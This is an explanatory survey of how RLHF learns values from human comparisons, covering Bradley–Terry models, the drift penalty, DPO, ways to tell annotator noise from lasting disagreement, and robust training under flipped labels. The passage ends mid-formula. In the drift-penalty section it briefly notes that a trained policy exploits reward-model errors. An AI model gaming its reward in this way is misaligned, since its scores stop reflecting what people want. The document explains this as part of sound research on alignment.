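# Learning Values from Human Feedback When Annotators Err or Disagree: What Can Be Guaranteed

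## How values are learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it produces. Developers apply it to a language model after the model has learned to predict text and before its release. An annotator, a person who judges model outputs for training, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each such judgment is called a comparison, and many thousands of them together shape how the model answers all its users. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF as one member of a wider family, preference fine-tuning, and notes that people often use the name loosely for several overlapping methods.

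Annotators make mistakes and hold different values, and either can divide their votes. Researchers have tried to prove what a system trained on divided votes will learn and what it cannot. Their proofs start from a few formulas.

### Why people judge instead of writing rules

People recognise good behaviour more easily than they describe it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, so a programmer would have to write that reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how. A robot trained on a rough approximation may score well without doing what the programmer wanted. Demonstration also fails when the robot has many joints and a body unlike ours. But a person can watch two short clips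 and tell which comes closer to the intended behaviour. In the paper's experiments, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare an average pair, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The paper used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and comparisons were just as useful for learning.

The case for language is similar. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that judgments about good answers are close to impossible to write down formally because they rest on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that politeness, tone and creativity have no single correct answer for a model to imitate.

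Developers write some of their values down. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5 that post-training aims at the values in a written constitution. The card also lists "preference selection" among the tasks of Anthropic's crowd workers. A list of principles does not settle which of two answers fits it better, and principles can conflict. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and developers then do not need human opinions. Liu and colleagues regard rewards based on such checks as a complement to RLHF, because these rewards do not directly capture helpfulness, safety or style.

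### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that became standard, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample prompts. It then trained the language model GPT-3 on these answers to produce the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. (A policy is the system seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.) Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.

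The team used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score meant to predict human preference. In the last step, the policy answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. No human labelled anything in that step, so the annotators' preferences influenced it only through the score.

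Suppose 100 annotators each judge the same two answers, A and B, and 70 prefer A while 30 prefer B. The win rate of A, the share of annotators who prefer it, is 70%. Divided votes like this are common. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two annotators drawn at random would agree on this pair about 58% of the time, so it is more contested than InstructGPT's average, though not unusual.

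### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To get from votes to scores, RLHF borrows a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the scores of the two answers. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the chance that an annotator prefers A, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance is 50%, and if A's score is higher by 2, it is 88%. Conversely, a 70% win rate for A corresponds to a score difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

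Many theoretical papers write the same model in terms of utility, a number for how good an answer is for a person, and add a parameter for choice sharpness, $\beta$, which says how reliably choices follow utilities:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u(A) - u(B))\big).$$

The 70% win rate implies a utility gap of 0.85 if $\beta = 1$ and 0.17 if $\beta = 5$. The votes on this pair determine only the product of $\beta$ and the utility gap. Standard training leaves $\beta$ out, so the learned score includes it as a scaling factor.

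Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. In practice the training minimises the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big),$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons, $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ the answer the annotator chose and $y^{-}$ the other one. In the running example a score gap of 3 in favour of A would cost only 0.05 for each of the 70 annotators who chose A, but 3.05 for each of the 30 who chose B, about 95 in total. A gap of zero costs 69. The minimum, about 61, lies at the gap of 0.85, exactly where the predicted win rate equals the observed one.

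The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves it unchanged, so comparisons cannot show whether two answers are both excellent or both poor. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

The formula uses one function $r$ for all annotators, so it assumes that their answers are noisy readings of a single utility function. Under this assumption, each of the 100 annotators had the same 70% chance of choosing A, and the 30 who chose B did so by chance. But those 30 may equally be people who would choose B every time. Liu and colleagues describe a common refinement that gives each annotator a separate $\beta$. This allows some annotators to be more careful than others, but still assumes that they all share one set of values. Halpern and colleagues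 point out that when annotators really do disagree, fitting one score to all of them amounts to using a voting rule. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT had learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of "human values".

### The penalty on drift

A policy trained only to score highly will exploit whatever the reward model gets wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already added a penalty to keep the trained policy from moving too far from the original model, and the penalty has stayed. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

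$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. It contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes its own answers than the reference policy did. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers close to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

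Take a reference policy that gives A and B equally often, and set $\lambda = 1$. Switching to A every time raises the average score by 0.42 and costs 0.69 in penalty, so it does not pay. Giving A 70% of the time gains 0.17 and costs 0.08. This second policy is in fact the best one available, as the exact solution of the objective shows:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

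where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For two answers the formula is easy to use. The trained policy's odds of A against B are the reference policy's odds multiplied by $(7/3)^{1/\lambda}$. The table applies this to the 70 to 30 vote and shows how often the trained policy gives A.

| Share of A under the reference policy | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
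| 20% | 37% | 58% | 99.92% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% | 99.99% |

The votes are the same in every cell. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) concluded more generally, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, that even a perfect reward model does not make the policy reproduce the annotators' split unless $\lambda$ is 1 and the reference policy is uniform. Real reference policies are far from uniform. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference policy usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer.

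Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for $r$ and substituted the result into the Bradley–Terry loss. Because $Z(x)$ cancels, this expresses the score gap between two answers through the policy's own probabilities. Training then adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons, but it still relies on the assumption of one shared utility function.

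### What a guarantee consists of

A robustness guarantee for such training has to specify how the labels arise, what the learned values should match, and how far from that target they can end up. For a simple guarantee in the running example, assume that one answer is truly better, that each annotator independently picks it with probability 0.7, and that the target is the better answer. Then, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws, the chance that the better answer fails to win a majority of 100 votes is at most $e^{-8}$, roughly 1 in 3,000. More annotators lower the bound further.

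The score gap inferred from votes depends on how people are assumed to choose. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, modified the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that a human answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people slip at some constant rate even when the better option is obvious. Under that assumption, the same 70 votes imply a score gap of 0.96 instead of 0.85.

The choice of target matters more, and it is not a mathematical question. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback from 75 countries, somebody asks who the president of South Africa is, and one model names Jacob Zuma and another Cyril Ramaphosa. If 30 of 100 annotators had picked Zuma, nobody would want a system that names Zuma 30% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues make the same point about a misconception that half of all people share. But Xiao and colleagues use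 the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as the answers. If 70 people prefer coffee and 30 prefer tea, a system that always suggests coffee fails to reflect the preference for tea, and a natural target is to suggest coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%.

Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer A and 30 prefer B. A policy that always gives A is perfect if the target is the majority's choice, but it is wrong by 30 percentage points if the target is the split, and a million more annotators would not improve it. The target also determines which annotator errors do damage, so neither a policy that follows the majority nor one that copies the split can be called robust until the target is specified. If ten annotators who prefer A choose B by mistake, the vote becomes 60 to 40. The majority policy does not change, while the copying policy moves by ten points. If two annotators make the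 same mistake when the vote would have been 51 to 49, the majority policy switches from always A to always B, while the copying policy moves by two points.

For the second target, Xiao and colleagues replaced the drift penalty with a term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. They proved that the best policy then reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly, 70 to 30 in this case. The proof assumes that an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to many answers holds, that the policy can represent any distribution, and that training finds the optimum. In practice, the new term alone made a small model, OPT-1.3B, produce text that did not read like human writing, so they limited the matching to answers that the reference policy already finds likely enough. Compared with standard RLHF, this version cut the measured distance between the policy's preferences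 and the reward model's by 41% on OPT-1.3B and 29% on Llama-2-7B.

Liu and colleagues name three other possible targets: the average utility of a population, the utility of a subgroup, and a separate utility for each user. They consider the choice among these the central statistical difficulty when annotators differ. If the target is the average, the 70 votes for A and 30 for B do not settle which answer is better, because the 30 may prefer B much more strongly than the 70 prefer A.

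## What a split vote among annotators can mean

The 70 to 30 vote also leaves open why 30 annotators chose B. At least three quite different populations could have produced it.

All 100 annotators may share one view, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and each pick A with probability 0.7. The 30 votes for B are then label noise, which means they don't reflect a stable difference between people. If everyone voted again, B would again get about 30 votes, but only about nine would come from people who chose B the first time.

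Or 70 people prefer A, 30 prefer B, and all of them would give the same answer tomorrow. This is persistent disagreement.

A split vote can also occur when 40 of 100 annotators prefer A and the other 60 have no preference. The interface makes everyone choose, so the 60 pick at random and split evenly. A gets 70 votes and B gets 30, although nobody prefers B.

A developer should respond differently in each case. Noise averages out over more votes, and methods exist for correcting it. Persistent disagreement remains however many votes are collected, and a developer who treats it as noise discards the views of 30 people. Votes from people without a preference contain no information about what anyone values, so the developer should ask a better question.

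### What anonymous votes determine

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much of this anyone can infer from the votes. In their model every annotator has a stable type, which covers anything lasting about the person that affects the choice: values, taste, or a particular reading of the instructions. Each time an annotator looks at the two answers, the reaction is +1 (prefers A), −1 (prefers B) or 0 (no strict preference, whether from a tie, indecision or an unwillingness to compare). The same person can react differently on different occasions. Write $m$ for a person's average reaction and $a$ for how often that person has no preference. Because the reaction is +1 or −1 only in the remaining cases, $|m| \le 1 - a$. Three quantities then describe the population:

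$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a].$$

The overall lean towards A is $\mu$, from −1 to 1. Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance in average reactions between people. The share of reactions without a preference is $\alpha$. The model uses neither utilities nor the Bradley–Terry formula, so a better formula for human choice would not change its results.

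In the standard set-up each annotator votes once, anonymously, and has to choose. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person with no preference tosses a fair coin. The win rate of A is then $(1+\mu)/2$, and a win rate of 70% gives $\mu = 0.4$. Their theorem is that the votes fix $\mu$ and nothing else. Every combination of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ with

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

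produces exactly the same votes, and no combination outside these limits is possible. For the 70 to 30 vote, $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to 0.6. If everyone has a preference, $\tau$ can be anything from 0 to 0.84.

Both limits follow from $|m| \le 1 - a$. Averaging this inequality over the population gives the limit on $\alpha$. Since $|m|$ is at most 1, $m^2 \le |m| \le 1 - a$, so the average of $m^2$ is at most $1 - \alpha$. Subtracting $\mu^2$ gives the limit on $\tau$. Every combination within these limits can occur. If everyone has the same type, $\tau = 0$. If each person always prefers A, always prefers B or never has a preference, $\tau$ reaches its upper limit. Mixing these two populations in different proportions gives every value of $\tau$ in between.

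You cannot tell whether a split is noise or lasting disagreement by collecting more votes of the same kind, because two populations with the same $\mu$ produce the same distribution of votes, however many there are. Any test for telling them apart has two error rates (mistaking noise for disagreement, and disagreement for noise) that add up to exactly 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Saravanan and colleagues prove the same for a dataset of many comparisons, provided the two populations have the same $\mu$ on each.

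### Asking twice and allowing abstention

Two different annotators disagree about A and B with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, in all of these populations. The chance that one annotator, asked twice, gives two different answers is

$$\frac{1 - \mu^2 - \tau}{2} = 0.42 - \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

When asked the same question twice, people disagree with themselves 42% of the time if the split is all noise and 0% of the time if it is all lasting disagreement. $\tau$ is twice the gap between how often different people disagree and how often people disagree with themselves. Two answers from one person have only the person's type in common. A slip in the first answer does not help predict the second, so any correlation between the two must come from lasting differences between people.

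Asking an annotator the same question twice does not reveal $\alpha$, because someone who tosses a coin each time looks just like someone whose preference really changes at random. An option to abstain separates the two cases, and $\alpha$ is then the share of judgments in which annotators use it. But abstention alone does not reveal $\tau$. Every row of the table produces the same 70 to 30 vote.

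| Population | τ | α | Annotators who contradict themselves when asked twice | Annotators who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 42% | 0% |
| 70 always prefer A, 30 always prefer B | 0.84 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 40 always prefer A, 60 never have a preference | 0.24 | 0.6 | 30% | 60% |
| 40 always prefer A, 60 change their minds at random | 0.24 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
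| Everyone prefers A on 40% of occasions and otherwise has no preference | 0 | 0.6 | 42% | 60% |

Each row has a different pair of values in the last two columns, so asking each annotator twice, with the option to abstain each time, identifies all three quantities. The third row also shows that $\tau$ can be above zero without two opposed camps, because some people lean towards A and others are indifferent, though nobody prefers B.

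How many judgments this takes depends on how fine a distinction one wants. Ten annotators asked twice are enough to tell the two extremes apart. If none of them changes answer, pure noise is very unlikely, since it would produce that result only 0.4% of the time. Intermediate cases need far more. Saravanan and colleagues consider a rule that sorts comparisons by two thresholds. If $\alpha$ is above its threshold, the developer should ask further questions. If only $\tau$ is above its threshold, the developer should personalise, and otherwise treat the split as noise. Let $\Gamma$ be the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold, $Q$ the number of comparisons to sort, and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of any mistake. Then it is enough to have, for each comparison,

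$$n_{\text{repeat}} \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{single}} \ge \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{abstain}} \ge \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta},$$

where the first number counts pairs of repeated judgments, the second ordinary single votes, and the third judgments with the option to abstain. For one comparison, a distance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, this means about 15,300 repeat pairs, 61,300 single votes and 960 judgments with abstention.

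These worst-case bounds overstate how many judgments are needed. In a simulation with 360 artificial comparisons, each with 512 single votes and at most 64 judgments of each other kind, the rule sorted the comparisons reliably when it had both repeats and abstentions. With single votes alone, it did no better than chance. Adding only repeats left it unable to distinguish missing preferences from noise, and adding only abstentions left it unable to distinguish lasting disagreement from noise.

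Even 64 repeats per comparison are impractical for a dataset that collects four or five votes on each, but a developer can still pool data across comparisons. The gap between the two disagreement rates, averaged over the dataset, gives the average of $\tau$. The developer could estimate this average to within roughly 0.09 by having one annotator judge each of about 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons twice, and two annotators judge each of another 1,000 once. The developer would then know how much of the disagreement in the dataset is lasting, but not which comparisons it occurs on.

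### Memory, fatigue and biased guesses

The formula for repeats assumes that, given the person's type, the second answer is independent of the first, which fails if annotators remember their first answer and repeat it. In the population where everyone picks A with probability 0.7, suppose half of the annotators do this. Across the population, annotators then contradict themselves 21% of the time instead of 42%, and the formula gives $\tau = 0.42$ although the true value is 0. If all of them do it, the formula gives 0.84, the same value as for a population with firm opinions, even though the first answers were pure noise.

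Fatigue usually has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate of $\tau$. In the population with 70 firm supporters of A and 30 of B, suppose tired annotators answer the second question by tossing a coin half of the time. They then contradict themselves 25% of the time, and the estimate falls from 0.84 to 0.34. A longer interval between the two questions weakens memory and lets people rest, but it also gives them time to change their minds, which the formula counts as noise even when the change is considered.

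The assumption of a fair coin matters even more. People without a preference may favour the longer answer or the one that appears first. Suppose 70 annotators have no preference and all pick A for one of these reasons, while the other 30 prefer B. The vote is again 70 to 30 for A, yet nobody prefers A. Saravanan and colleagues prove that forced choices no longer identify even $\mu$ if the size of this bias is unknown. They assumed a fair coin to give forced choices the best possible chance.

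An option to abstain solves this problem only if people use it exactly when they have no preference. Someone in a hurry may abstain to avoid reading two long answers. A single abstain option also groups people who find the answers equally good with people who find them impossible to compare, though separate buttons would distinguish them.

### What annotators disagree about

The theorem concerns what is possible, while *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens in practice, using two datasets built mostly from real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers. They could call a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences for 12,000 pairs from the differences in score. The paper counted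 a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them reported ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, several of which can apply to one pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one model wrote 356 words on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and another wrote 53. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of pairs respectively, and taste in creative writing to 14% and 22%. The prompt was ambiguous in 20% and 22%. When told to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server while the other tried to behave like one. Annotators also disagreed about when a model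 should refuse a request and how it should word the refusal. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously than others, contributed to 14% and 24%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because three of the researchers assigned the causes by reading the answers, with moderate agreement among themselves (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and nobody asked the annotators to judge the same pair again. When two answers differ in length, annotators may split because they prefer different lengths, or because an undecided annotator might choose the short answer one day and the long one the next. Still, in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, annotators significantly preferred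 opposite answers. Careless mistakes are a less likely explanation for these splits, and so are forced choices, since annotators could choose a tie or give equal scores.

Whatever the cause of a split, reward models scored the two answers almost as far apart as when annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict scores from 1 to 5, after combining the annotators' labels by majority. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 1.57 points on held-out pairs where no annotator dissented from the majority's choice. It was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

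### Annotators who contradict themselves

Some existing datasets happen to contain repeat ratings by the same annotator. In PRISM, the feedback dataset from 75 countries, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 683 pairs of ratings that an annotator had given to nearly the same exchange. In 20% of these pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, annotators gave such conflicting ratings to similar prompts in 36% of 673 cases.

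In 44 of the conflicts in PRISM, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One annotator saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers given without holding an opinion. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. The researchers classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One annotator, for example, rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four more conflicts looked like misreadings of the task, and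 one like a real but unsettled opinion.

The 44 cases show that the same person can rate the same text very differently, but these proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are in preference data, because the sample contains only contradictions. The researchers also classified the cases largely by content. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, and they classified all 18 conflicts over generic exchanges as non-attitudes.

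PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of 281 cases an annotator's ratings of the two versions were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. An annotator can react consistently to each wording even when the two reactions contradict each other, so repeating questions with identical wording would count both reactions as lasting. Varying the wording and the order of the answers between the two judgments would be safer.

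Consistency does not prove a difference in values either. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each would answer consistently, and $\tau$ would be high. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that clearer instructions would then be a better remedy than a personalised model.

In PluriHarms, annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were symmetric noise around a shared opinion, removing these annotators should change few verdicts except close ones.

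The new verdicts may be no better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale. Filtering out inconsistent annotators could therefore remove lenient ones along with careless ones. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits did little or nothing to explain who was inconsistent, so developers could not use them to screen annotators in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward models trained on the data.

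### When several answers are acceptable

People may also have no strict preference because more than one answer is good, but a comparison doesn't show this. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead showed 20 Malaysian participants locally relevant prompts, each with three model-written answers, and asked them to mark each answer as acceptable or not. Participants could accept all three or none. The final dataset had 107 prompts, each rated by three participants. For 79% of prompts, at least two of the three raters accepted two or more answers. In 70% of the 321 individual judgments, the participant accepted more than one answer.

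The paper opens with the example of the year Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia, so either year is defensible. If annotators had to choose between the two, there would always be a winner, and Chua and colleagues argue that the format can therefore create the agreement it seems to measure.

The study shows that people readily accept several answers, but its headline figures do not show that these acceptances reflect coherent, shared views. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted every answer at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers accepted by a majority, and about 72% of judgments would have included more than one accepted answer. The observed figures were almost the same, at 79% and 70%. The written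 reasons are better evidence of coherent views. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it balanced these concerns and offered realistic options.

A person can also find two answers acceptable without being indifferent between them, so the 70% is not an estimate of $\alpha$. The sample was small, and the researchers chose prompts on which Malaysians' backgrounds might affect the answer.

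None of these three studies asked annotators to repeat the same comparison with an option to abstain, so they do not show how much noise, lasting disagreement and missing preferences each contribute to split votes in real preference data. Anyone who fits a reward model has to assume how much each contributes. The simplest assumption is that one answer is right and every vote against it is an error.

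## Guarantees against mislabelled comparisons when one answer is right

If all annotators share one utility function, training has a definite target. Researchers have proved how close training can get to that target when labels flip at random, when some annotators are less reliable than others, and when an adversary rewrites part of the dataset. These results extend a guarantee for uncorrupted data.

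### What undamaged comparisons guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assumed that an answer's score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$. The features come from a pre-trained language model without its last layer, and training only has to find the weights $\theta$. Annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with the true weights $\theta^*$. If $\hat\theta$ minimises the logistic loss on $n$ comparisons, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

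$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot z_i\big)^2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $z_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$. The left-hand side is the typical error in the score gap between two answers that annotators compared. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The factor $C$ grows quickly with the largest possible score gap, because nearly unanimous votes reveal little about how large a gap is. Gaps of 5 and 7, for example, both give win rates above 99%.

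The bound covers only the kinds of pairs in the data, but training pushes the policy towards whichever answer scores highest. Suppose annotators compared A with B thousands of times, but compared a poor answer C with A only once, and C won by luck. The loss on that one vote keeps falling as C's score rises, so C gets the highest score the model allows, and more votes on A and B won't change this. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which always choosing the answer with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large the dataset.

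Zhu and colleagues address this by judging each policy by the low end of its confidence interval. An answer that few comparisons bear on has a wide interval and therefore a low score. The trained policy's shortfall in reward then shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, times a factor that is small if the data cover the answers the best policy would give, even if they don't cover bad answers. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They see the drift penalty in standard training as a rough form of the same caution.

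### Random flips at a known rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, added one kind of damage. After an annotator chooses, chance reverses the label with probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$, whatever the prompt and the answers. If $p$ is the win rate of A without flips, the observed win rate is

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{\tilde p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

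With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a 70% vote for A corresponds to a true win rate of 75% and a score gap of 1.10 instead of 0.85. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.05$ because half of the random answers are right by luck.

Most datasets contain too few votes on each pair to correct win rates one at a time, so Chowdhury and colleagues corrected the loss. Write $\ell_A$ for the logistic loss of a vote for A and $\ell_B$ for that of a vote for B. The corrected losses $\hat\ell_A$ and $\hat\ell_B$ should equal the original ones on average, after flips:

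$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell_A + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell_B = \ell_A, \qquad \varepsilon\,\hat\ell_A + (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell_B = \ell_B.$$

Multiply the left equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the right one by $\varepsilon$, then subtract. Since $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$, this gives

$$\hat\ell_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_A - \varepsilon\,\ell_B}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each recorded vote for A counts as 1.125 votes for A and −0.125 votes for B. The 70 votes for A and 30 for B therefore become 75 and 25, which matches the corrected win rate. Robust DPO is direct preference optimization with this loss, and the same correction also works for training a separate reward model.

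The correction increases sampling error. The observed win rate changes by only $1-2\varepsilon$ points when the true rate changes by one point, so a one-point chance error in the observed rate becomes an error of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ points in the corrected rate. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so reaching the same accuracy takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10%, about 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%, and at 50% the labels contain no information.

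For the whole policy, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the shortfall in expected reward is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa$ is large if the reference policy rarely produces some kinds of answers. The proof requires that the learner knows $\varepsilon$, that the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, and that the logarithms of the policy's probabilities are linear in fixed features. For a neural network whose features also change during training, their bound contains a further term that more data does not remove.

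An earlier heuristic, conservative DPO, counts each label as $1-\varepsilon$ of a vote for the recorded winner and $\varepsilon$ of a vote for the loser. On the 70 to 30 vote with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it fits a win rate of 66%, which is further from the true 75% than the uncorrected 70%. It pulls fitted win rates toward 50%, whereas robust DPO pushes them away from it. If a pair has only one vote, the ordinary loss levels off at zero as the score gap grows, but robust DPO's loss falls without limit because it gives the loser a negative vote. The proof avoids this by capping the size of the model's weights.

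In the main experiment, the language model GPT-2 Large continued film reviews from their first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A sentiment classifier scored how positive the continuations were, and this score served as the true reward. The researchers flipped 40% of the 10,000 training comparisons at random. Average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as with ordinary DPO on clean data. With a separate reward model, the correction raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.94. The test favoured the method because the flips exactly followed the error model that the method assumes, and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

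### Annotators of unequal reliability

A single flip rate gives every annotator's vote the same weight, although some annotators are more careful or know more. If an annotator picks the right answer with probability $q$, their vote multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is right by $q/(1-q)$. Suppose the 70 annotators who chose A are right 55% of the time and the 30 who chose B are right 70% of the time. The votes for A then multiply its odds by about $e^{14}$ and the votes for B multiply its odds by about $e^{25}$, so B is almost certainly the right answer even though it lost the vote. Developers don't know these probabilities in advance, so they have to estimate them together with the utilities.

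Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let choice sharpness depend on a description $z$ of the annotator, such as age or education:

$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\big(\beta(z)\,(u(A)-u(B))\big), \qquad \beta(z) = \psi_0(z) + \gamma\cdot\psi(z).$$

All annotators share the utility function $u$. The functions $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known, and training has to learn $\gamma$ and $u$. It does so in alternation, adjusting the utilities with the reliabilities fixed and then the reliabilities with the utilities fixed. After $T$ rounds on $n$ comparisons, the squared error of both sets of parameters together is at most

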